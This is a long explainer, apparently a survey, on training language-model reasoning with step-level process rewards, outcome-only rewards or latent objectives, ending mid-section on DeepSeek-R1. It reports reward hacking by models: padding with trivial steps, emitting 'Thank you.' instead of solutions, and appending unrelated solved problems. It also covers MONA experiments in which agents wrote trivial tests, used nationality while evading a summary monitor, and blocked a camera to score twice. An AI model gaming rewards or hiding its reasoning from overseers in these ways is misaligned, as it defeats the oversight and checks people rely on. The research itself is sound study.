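# Supervising a model's reasoning: labels on each step versus latent objectives

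## Where a training signal can act on reasoning

A language model can write out the steps of its reasoning before it answers a question, or it can do the intermediate work in its internal states. The three main ways to train this reasoning are to score each step, to score only the final answer, and to apply an objective to internal states that nobody reads. Researchers disagree about which of these produces good reasoning, and about how much a person can check or change afterwards.

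### How a model produces text

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes generation as a loop. The model takes a sequence of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. The program picks the most probable word, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Current models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the loop is the same.

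Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, meaning a list of numbers. In a Transformer, the usual design for language models, a stack of layers then updates that vector. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and passes the result through a small network. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) puts the whole process in two expressions:

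$$h_t = F_\theta(E(x_1),\dots,E(x_t)), \qquad p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{Softmax}(W h_t).$$

Here $E$ turns a token into a vector, $F_\theta$ is the stack of layers, and $h_t$ is the hidden state the layers output at position $t$. The matrix $W$ converts $h_t$ into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts.

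A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. It helps partly because the model reads what it has written as input for the next step. Attention carries information from earlier tokens only upwards through the layers, so a result that appears near the top layer cannot return to the bottom layer unless the model writes it down. Once the model has written an intermediate result such as "102", the next step can start from it. Hanada gives an explanation that relies less on architecture, which is that a chain of thought splits a problem into pieces that are each easy enough to need no reasoning.

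In hidden reasoning, the model takes the hidden state $h_t$, or some transformation of it, as its next input instead of a written token. After a number of these latent steps, it returns to text and writes the answer. Looped models similarly pass hidden states through the same layers several times.

### How a loss or a reward changes the weights

A loss is a number that measures how far an output lies from a target. For text it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target token. Suppose that after "17 × 6 =" a model gives "102" a probability of 0.6. The loss is then −ln 0.6, about 0.51; at a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.11. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight lowers the loss, and training makes that change, over and over:

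$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the change.

A reward needs no target text. The model writes its own attempt $y$ at a question $x$, and a checker or a judge returns a score $R$. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest estimate of how the weights should then move so as to raise the expected reward $J$:

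$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule for choosing the next token, and $b(x)$ is a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts at the same question. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt beats the baseline and less likely if it falls short. The same multiplier applies to every token, whether or not it was useful. Bista treats supervising a whole solution with one number at the end as the central difficulty of rewarding long solutions.

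### Written traces and hidden traces

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe both kinds of reasoning with a single formula in two stages. Given an input $x$, the model first produces a trace of $M$ intermediate steps, and then an answer $a$ that depends on the input and the trace:

$$z_{1:M}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x), \qquad a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, z_{1:M}).$$

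A step $z_t$ may be a stretch of ordinary text, a hidden state or the output of an internal layer. Li and colleagues call the process explicit reasoning if the model outputs the steps as text alongside the answer, and implicit reasoning if it outputs only the answer. "Hidden reasoning" here means implicit reasoning. Saying that a hidden trace is "drawn" is partly a matter of notation, because a written token is normally drawn at random, but a model that feeds $h_t$ straight back in makes no random choice at that step.

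Li and colleagues compare written and hidden reasoning on six dimensions. Anyone can read a written trace and check its logic, but writing it takes time and computation. A hidden trace is more compact and quicker to produce, but researchers can study it only indirectly, for example by training a small model, called a probe, to recover information from hidden states. A written trace tends to follow one line of reasoning, since each token rules out alternatives, while a hidden state can in principle hold several at once. The paper also suggests that hidden reasoning arguably resembles silent thought and written reasoning resembles explaining oneself aloud.

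The remaining difference is how finely each kind of reasoning can be supervised. On this account, people can steer explicit reasoning through the prompt and fine-tune it with a loss on each step. Implicit reasoning is supervised less directly, since it is either shaped by latent objectives or emerges in training without anyone specifying it. A latent objective is a loss or reward that shapes hidden reasoning without stating in words what each step should be. The contrast fairly describes common practice, but the two-stage formula doesn't require it, because the formula doesn't specify which part of the process a developer scores.

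Explicit and implicit reasoning overlap more than their definitions suggest. A model that writes its steps still computes every token through hidden states, and *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that those states often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. "Explicit" therefore means only that the model writes out a trace. That trace may still be unsound, meaning its reasoning is invalid, or unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

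### One problem, four places to act

Take a small word problem. There are 17 boxes of 6 pens, 4 pens are broken, and 2 schools share the rest equally. How many pens does each school get? A sound trace runs:

17 × 6 = 102
102 − 4 = 98
98 / 2 = 49

Now set a flawed trace beside it:

17 × 6 = 104
104 − 6 = 98
98 / 2 = 49

The multiplication comes out 2 too high. The subtraction then takes away 2 too many, because it uses the number of pens in a box instead of the number of broken pens. The errors cancel, so the answer is right.

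People can change how a model handles this problem in four places, and the prompt takes the least effort. A user can ask for step-by-step working or put a similar problem with its worked solution before the question. This changes the input $x$ but not the weights, so the effect lasts only while the wording stays in the prompt. Asking for working makes the model more likely to write three lines, but it doesn't score them, and the flawed lines satisfy the request as well as the sound ones do.

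Step-level supervision scores each written line separately. In its simplest form, the developer supplies the sound trace as target text, and the loss falls as the model gives more probability to "102", then to "98", then to "49". Alternatively, the model writes its own solution and someone labels the lines. Hanada reproduces an algebra problem on which a human marked five steps as positive and the sixth and last as negative, because it took the wrong value from a correct equation. The final answer was wrong too, so an answer check would also have rejected the solution, but it would not have located the mistake. The two checks give different results on the flawed pens trace, where a labeller rejects the first two lines but an answer check accepts the solution because it ends in the right number.

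The third line is harder to mark. Dividing 98 by 2 does give 49, but the 98 came from bad working. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, each made up of the question and all steps up to a given point, because once an error occurs, the correctness of any later step by itself is ill-defined. The choice affects the training signal. Bista defines a process reward as the sum of the rewards for the individual steps, so if each valid step earns one point, the sound trace earns three. The flawed trace earns one point if the judge marks the division on its own, and none if the judge marks prefixes. The judge is often a process reward model, a second model trained to score each written step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a model can be biased or miscalibrated.

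Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, typically giving one point if it matches the key and zero otherwise. If four attempts at the pens problem consist of the sound trace, the flawed trace and two traces that end in wrong numbers, the average reward is 0.5. With that average as the baseline, both traces that end in 49 score half a point above it. The update then makes the flawed trace's "104" more likely after "17 × 6 =", just as it makes the sound trace's "102" more likely. Bista's table of common failures includes a correct answer with invalid reasoning and lists an outcome-only reward as the likely cause.

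This flaw would probably not survive much training. If the number of broken pens were 10, the right answer would be 46, but the same two slips would still produce 49 and earn no reward. Errors rarely cancel by luck across many problems, so the training signal discourages them on average. A shortcut is more likely to survive because it repeatedly scores well in training without the intended reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) gives memorised patterns and spurious correlations as examples of shortcuts that outcome-only rewards allow.

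A reward can also depend on the format of the written trace but not its content. Hanada describes two rewards used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. One was for a correct answer, and the other was for placing the working between a pair of markers. Both traces in the pens example would earn both rewards if they were placed between the markers.

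That leaves an objective on hidden states. Suppose the model goes through three latent steps and then writes "49". There are no lines to label, only three vectors, and a developer has to decide what to ask of them. One option is to ask nothing directly and compute the loss on the answer. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, define this loss as an average over the tokens of the answer. Each token contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, once the model has the question, the latent steps and the answer so far. If "49" is a single token, the loss on the pens problem comes down to

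$$-\ln p_\theta(\text{49}\mid x, z_{1:3}),$$

where $z_{1:3}$ stands for the three latent steps. The vectors have no targets of their own. They change because the answer depends on them, and the gradient runs back from "49" through each of them in turn. Another option is to compare the hidden reasoning with written reasoning. CODI, as *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes it, uses one model both as a teacher that writes its steps and as a student that reasons in hidden states, with an extra loss that transfers what the teacher does to the student. A hidden counterpart of the flawed trace could end in the same "49", and a reader would have nothing to cross out.

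### What is scored, and whether anyone can read it

The pens problem raises two questions that are easy to confuse in discussions of "latent" and "explicit" training. The first is whether the score depends on the answer or on each step, and the second is whether a person can read the steps. All four combinations of answers are possible.

| | Steps written as text | Steps held in hidden states |
|---|---|---|
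| Score depends on the answer alone | The model writes three lines, and a checker compares the last number with 49 | The model computes three vectors, and the loss depends only on the probability of "49" |
| Score depends on each step | Every line has its own label, reward or target text | Every vector has its own target, such as the text "17 × 6 = 102" for the first |

The usual contrast leaves out the lower right cell. *SIM-CoT* (2025) is an example of it. During training, a decoder, which is an auxiliary network, ties each latent step to the text of the corresponding written step. The developers then remove the decoder, so the working model reasons in vectors that nobody reads, although each vector was trained with a sentence as its target. This is step-level supervision of hidden reasoning, and it falls outside the definition of a latent objective because the training targets specify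 in words what each step should be.

Chen and colleagues tested the upper right cell directly by training GPT-2, a small and old model, on school mathematics problems with the answer loss alone. The model with latent steps was no more accurate than one with no intermediate steps, and most of the training signal reached only the first latent step. When they added supervision drawn from written steps, the model recovered much of the lost performance, so hidden states as such can't explain the failure. A test of one small model doesn't establish how larger ones would behave.

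The terminology is not settled either. *SIM-CoT* classes Coconut, an early method that feeds hidden states back as inputs, as answer-level supervision. Chen and colleagues class it as process supervision, because its training replaces the written steps with latent ones in stages and keeps the remaining written steps as targets. Both labels have a basis, since no latent step in Coconut has its own target text, but the written steps that follow it still shape what it must contain.

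## The case for supervising each written step

An answer check gives the flawed pens trace full marks, but a labeller who reads it line by line rejects it. Supporters of step-level supervision expect that difference to matter more as tasks grow longer and their results become harder to check. Writing for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made the general argument. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust every part of a system according to how well the whole performs. Their example is MuZero, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. One of its networks looks like a model of the world, but training optimises all the networks together for high rewards and internal consistency, so that network may contain nothing a person could interpret. At the other end, people trust a system because they understand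 what each part is for. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

To build the second kind of system, developers have to break a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, then collect human demonstrations or feedback for each. For example, someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them might clarify the question, search for papers, check each study's population and risk of bias, and combine the findings of the studies that pass. A person can judge any of these steps without waiting to see what the supplements do.

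Ought gives two reasons for preferring such systems. The first is that many important tasks have no outcome to train on, or none for decades. A developer can quickly measure whether a video held someone's attention, but not whether a policy turned out well over 30 years, so outcome training would improve AI at persuasion faster than at long-range planning. The second is that outcome measures are proxies, and a sufficiently capable system might find it easier to corrupt a sensor or an institution than to achieve what the measure was meant to track. Ought argues that this failure may be avoidable if people understand why each component does its job and nobody optimises the components against a distant outcome. It calls this approach "safety by construction".

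Ought acknowledges that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that it had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Ought also concedes that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training picks whatever weights make the whole network work. Supervising a chain of thought therefore covers the written steps but not how the network's layers produce them.

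OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) applies process supervision to language models. The company argues that this method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward a process that nobody would approve. It also reports a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers give up for a safer method, but in mathematics the method OpenAI considered safer was also more accurate. OpenAI said it did not know how far this result would extend beyond mathematics.

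### From worked solutions to step labels

When a model learns by imitating a worked solution with steps $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the training loss is the sum over all the solution's tokens, a quantity called cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{t\in s_k}\ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "102", 0.9 to "98" and 0.95 to "49" on the correctly reasoned pens trace, and is certain of every other token. The loss is 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.67, and most of the correction goes to the multiplication. The signal is precise, but it measures how closely the model matches a particular text. A model that works out 17 × 6 as 60 + 42 is reasoning validly but still gets a higher loss. The model also trains only on correct prefixes, so it gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

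Labels on the model's own steps address both problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment behind OpenAI's claims. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with one step per line. Human labellers marked each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example because it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

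Because labellers' time was expensive, the team showed them solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random. Labellers also stopped at the first incorrect step. As a result, both kinds of supervision provide the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

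A process reward model learns from such labels as a classifier. After the last token of step $k$ it outputs a probability $r_k$ that the step is correct, and with a label $y_k$ of 1 or 0 the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_k=-\big[y_k\ln r_k+(1-y_k)\ln(1-r_k)\big].$$

If the model gives "17 × 6 = 104" a 0.7 probability of being correct and the labeller marked it wrong, the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. Training then lowers that probability.

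Lightman and colleagues tested the finished reward model with a procedure called best-of-n. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, the reward model chose one solution per problem, and the researchers checked the chosen answer. The process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained to predict only whether the final answer was right and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The gap widened as the number of candidates grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

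The full-scale models were hard to compare fairly because the outcome model had trained on about ten times as much data, drawn at random, while the process model's data leaned towards wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They also gave better results than outcome labels supplied by the large model. Those labels are less likely than an answer key to pass a solution with bad reasoning, so the advantage of step labels did not come only from catching correct answers reached by bad reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found similar final accuracy for the two methods on easier school problems.

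The accuracies are now out of date. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 83.3% on MATH in a single attempt per problem. A more lasting limitation is that the experiment showed that step labels produce a better reward model for judging solutions, but never trained the generator on that model's scores. OpenAI's claim about training a model to reason in approved ways concerns a further stage, which uses those scores as rewards and turned out to be much harder.

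### Labels without human labellers

Experts are slow and costly, so most later work replaces them. Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, estimates the quality of a step from what tends to follow it. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, a program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model complete it several times, and calculates the share of these completions, called rollouts, that reach the right answer. Gao and colleagues used a lenient yes-or-no version that labels a step correct if any of eight rollouts succeeds.

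Such labels need only an answer key, but they measure whether the model can reach the right answer from a step, whereas a human labeller judges whether the reasoning is valid. They are therefore a form of outcome supervision applied to each step. If a step leaves a one-in-ten chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of eight attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so a poor step often counts as correct. The problem is worse in the flawed pens trace, which has reached 98 after its second line. Almost any completion will divide by 2 and write 49, so the rollouts label a prefix that contains two errors as correct.

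Other methods try to base step labels on whether each step is valid. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. The aim is supervision that is cheaper than expert labeling and more reliable than another model's judgment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues against using learned judges at all, because a process reward model is opaque and can be gamed in ways that an answer check cannot. Instead, it has the model compose declared operations, and a program checks that each operation's inputs and outputs match their declared types. This check can catch an operation that returns text instead of a number, but it would miss a wrong number unless it also covered the arithmetic.

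### How the scores are combined

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Other rules can reverse the ranking. For example, if solution A has two steps, scored 0.9 and 0.5, and solution B has eight steps, all scored 0.9, multiplying the scores ranks A higher (0.45 to about 0.43), but using the lowest step score ranks B higher (0.9 to 0.5).

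| Rule | Trace A | Trace B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.45 | 0.43 | A |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |
| Sum | 1.4 | 7.2 | B |

Under the product rule, eight small risks score slightly worse than one large one. The minimum depends only on the weakest step, and the sum grows with every step with a positive score. Formatting also affects the rules differently. If the writer of trace B merged its steps into two groups of four, a well-calibrated scorer would give each group 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The product would stay at 0.43, but the minimum would fall from 0.9 to 0.66 and the sum from 7.2 to 1.3, although the reasoning had not changed.

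A poor rule for combining step scores only occasionally picks the wrong candidate in best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning the model adapts to whatever the rule rewards. Reinforcement learning usually sums the step scores, because a standard algorithm credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards.

Gao and colleagues documented the consequence. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with a reward for correct answers plus the scores of a process reward model. The model solved 24.9% of MATH problems before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the process scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and kept falling. The model had learned to write long strings of very short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula",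 which scored above 0.95, and then steps of a single word or emoji. The scores on that one response added up to 146.42. A correct answer carried a weight of only 5 in this setup, so solving the problem would have added little to the reward.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. "Clip" subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, trace B gets no reward, trace A loses 0.4 for its weak step, and padding no longer adds reward. "Delta" rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When the algorithm adds a step's reward to those that follow, the intermediate terms cancel, so the step gets credit equal to its own score however many steps follow. The last step gets no process reward because the answer check covers it. With both remedies, the small model reached 31.4%, less than a point above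 training on answers alone. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 83.3% to 83.4% by the same measure. On this comparison, the most direct one, the remedies mainly stopped the process rewards from doing harm, though gains were larger when the models sampled their answers at random.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. Their method gives each step a weight that rises steeply as its score falls:

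$$r^*_k=\frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_k .$$

At $T=0.1$, the setting they used, the weighted scores add up to 0.51 for trace A, close to its minimum of 0.5, and to 0.9 for trace B. Steps up to and including the weakest one share its score as credit, and later steps get almost none.

In one response from the training runs, the first three steps planned the solution and scored well, but later steps made errors in carrying out the plan. Training with the sum made the planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model drifted towards writing plans without solving anything. Training with the minimum made every step less likely, with the largest drop for the first incorrect one. Runs that used the sum collapsed at training step 25, while runs that used the minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on process scores alone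 averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 48.3% for one trained on correct answers, and the model trained on process scores learned about three times as fast.

The minimum delayed the exploitation but did not end it. At step 270 the model began to output "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Because the reward model reads from left to right, it did not mark these openings as errors and could not detect that no solution would follow. Supplying the correct answer for a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse and raised the average to 53.3%, five points above answer-only training, but nine tenths of that advantage came from a single benchmark.

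Models exploit other reward rules in different ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) based 40% of the reward on the average step score, and models broke simple operations into needless sub-steps because the extra easy steps raised the average. When a judge assessed the whole response at once, some models attempted the problem and then appended a different problem with its solution, which earned full marks. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewarded only the steps before the first error. Models then split the faulty step into many small ones, most of them correct, which extended the rewarded stretch. Withholding the reward from the last part of that stretch removed much of the incentive and improved accuracy.

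These failures all arise because marking a step "correct" doesn't mean it was needed, so a model trained to earn such marks learns to write correct but unnecessary steps. Such problems help explain why DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

### What happens after the first error

PRM800K has a gap that mattered little in 2023. Its labels stop at the first mistake, while current reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. A scorer that treats everything after an error as spoiled will undervalue them. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, drop that assumption. Their model treats the reasoning at each point as either valid or carrying an unresolved error. For each new step it predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$,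 the chance that it puts right an earlier error. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t,\qquad p_0=1.$$

Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 104" and then "wait, that should be 102". If the first step has a break probability (the chance that it introduces an error) of 0.8, validity falls to 0.2. If the second has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability (the chance that it fixes an earlier error) of 0.9, validity recovers to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. Without repair, validity would end at 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, because the formula would only multiply the chances that each step introduces no error. Lightman and colleagues used the same kind of product.

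Linking the steps also lets cheap outcome labels help train the earlier steps. A human label trains $p_t$ at its own step, while an outcome label applies directly only to the last value. Because that value depends on every earlier break and repair, the outcome label's gradient reaches all of them. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many examples labelled only for the final result.

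Their model reached 74.4% as a best-of-n selector, averaged over six generators. A model trained on outcome labels alone reached 73.9%, and a conventional one trained on the same step labels reached 69.1%. The human labels therefore added little to choosing among finished solutions. They helped more with locating errors, since removing them lowered the score on a benchmark for finding the first faulty step by 9.6 points.

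In reinforcement learning, Gan and colleagues used the process scores only when every attempt at a problem had failed and the answer check therefore gave no signal. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 65.4%, against 63.0% for training on answers alone. Training with the conventional process reward model gave 59.0%, slightly below the model's 59.2% before training. The gain over answer-only training came entirely from AIME, a difficult competition, where accuracy was 38.9% against 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks combined, the new method did very slightly worse. A signal used only when all attempts fail might be expected to help most on hard problems, but the evidence for this pattern comes from one small test.

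Even a scorer that allows for repair may identify the wrong step as the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistaken step can look reasonable when the model writes it and become visibly wrong only through its consequences. For example, a substitution in an algebra problem might look correct until it yields a negative length four lines later. They prove that no method that judges each step only by what precedes it can detect every such case at the earliest possible point. Their method also checks whether each step supports the next, then works backwards from the visible failure to its likely origin. Most process reward models score steps from left to right, so they mark each step without that later evidence.

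### Extending the idea to agents

Agents raise the stakes, because their steps change the world and can change the evidence by which someone judges them later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, return to Ought's worry about gaming and argue that step-level rewards alone don't meet it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in state $s_i$ chooses the action $a_i$ that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn later:

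$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the future. It can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking step now because that step makes a later reward easier to get. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the sum. The agent maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer. It has no incentive to learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see.

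Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial environments. In one, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and a second for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and then code that passed them but failed a separate set of proper tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not use the second to train the first step. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but higher on the proper tests.

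In a loan task, the applicant's nationality always predicted the recorded decision. The model wrote a summary before deciding, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in it. Under ordinary training, the monitor penalised almost nothing, yet the model's decisions came to depend on nationality, which did not happen under MONA.

The last environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned one point, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. The approval signal came from the known value of the intended strategy. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at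 which it succeeded without cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a reward similar to rollout labels. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen model finish the job, much as Math-Shepherd scores a step by its completions. The agent's decisions again depended on nationality, even though it still optimised one step at a time. They concluded that approval must reflect whether a step seems good in advance, not what it turns out to achieve. By that standard, many of the automatic labels that made process reward models affordable are not the kind of supervision Ought had in mind.

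MONA does not prevent an undesirable step that scores well by itself. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. One-step optimisation would not necessarily have prevented the padding that Gao and colleagues observed either, since lines such as "Understand pattern" earned high scores of their own. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as they can evaluate accurately, so the method still depends on the judge's accuracy.

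The environments were also designed to allow cheating. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the programming task the prompt described the model as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. The results are better evidence for the account of incentives than for how often such problems arise in practice.

MONA also reduces performance, because an agent that ignores later rewards will collect less reward than one that pursues them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with move 37 of the second game in the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. Expert observers first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go, this loss would bring no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly.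 Where the reward is only a proxy, an overseer can't easily tell a brilliant move from a successful cheat, and MONA gives up both. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend accepting this loss for the systems of early 2025 and advised closer monitoring first.

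## The case for rewarding only the result

Supporters of outcome supervision want training to keep producing results like Move 37, which AlphaGo found because its training rewarded winning. They think people should specify the goal, supply a reliable check on whether the model has reached it, and let training find the steps.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this case for language models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Human-written reasoning is slow to collect and carries its writers' biases, and Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained to copy it can do no better than its examples. Worked solutions also tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts a model would benefit from learning. Guo and colleagues concluded that the key to better reasoning was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and that large-scale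 human annotation was unnecessary.

When a question has a definite answer, a program can easily check a model's response by comparing a number with a key or running code against test cases, and nobody has to decide what counts as a step. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts such tasks with training a chatbot to suit its readers, where the reward is subjective. DeepSeek left out proofs even from its mathematics training, which used 26,000 questions, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

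### How the group-relative method works

Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it with the same one-or-zero answer check used in the pens example. RLVR algorithms differ in how they set the baseline.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial solution. This network is usually about as large as the model in training. Its task is also hard when solutions are long, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no value model. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same question and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's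 average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. In the earlier group of four attempts at the pens problem, the rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. As before, every token in an attempt gets the same multiplier.

| Attempt | Lines | Reward | Advantage of every token |
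|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17 × 6 = 102; 102 − 4 = 98; 98 / 2 = 49 | 1 | +1 |
| Flawed | 17 × 6 = 104; 104 − 6 = 98; 98 / 2 = 49 | 1 | +1 |
| Slip in line 2 | 17 × 6 = 102; 102 − 4 = 96; 96 / 2 = 48 | 0 | −1 |
| Slip in line 1 | 17 × 6 = 112; 112 − 4 = 108; 108 / 2 = 54 | 0 | −1 |

Training on this group reinforces both wrong steps in the flawed trace but gives no net reinforcement to the correct product, "102". That number follows the same words in the first and third attempts, so its +1 and −1 cancel. The signal favours sound steps only on average, over many attempts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that others can check the written reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

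The full objective adds two restraints on how far the model moves:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\Big].$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If $A_i$ is positive, training raises $\rho_i$, but the clip removes any benefit from raising it above $1+\varepsilon$. The last term, scaled by $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant in which each token has its own ratio, but all tokens in an attempt share one advantage.

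Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. If one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

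### What DeepSeek trained and what appeared

DeepSeek released its results in January 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. The first model, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer, and it rewarded only the answer and the format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, this stage cost about $202,000, excluding the base model.

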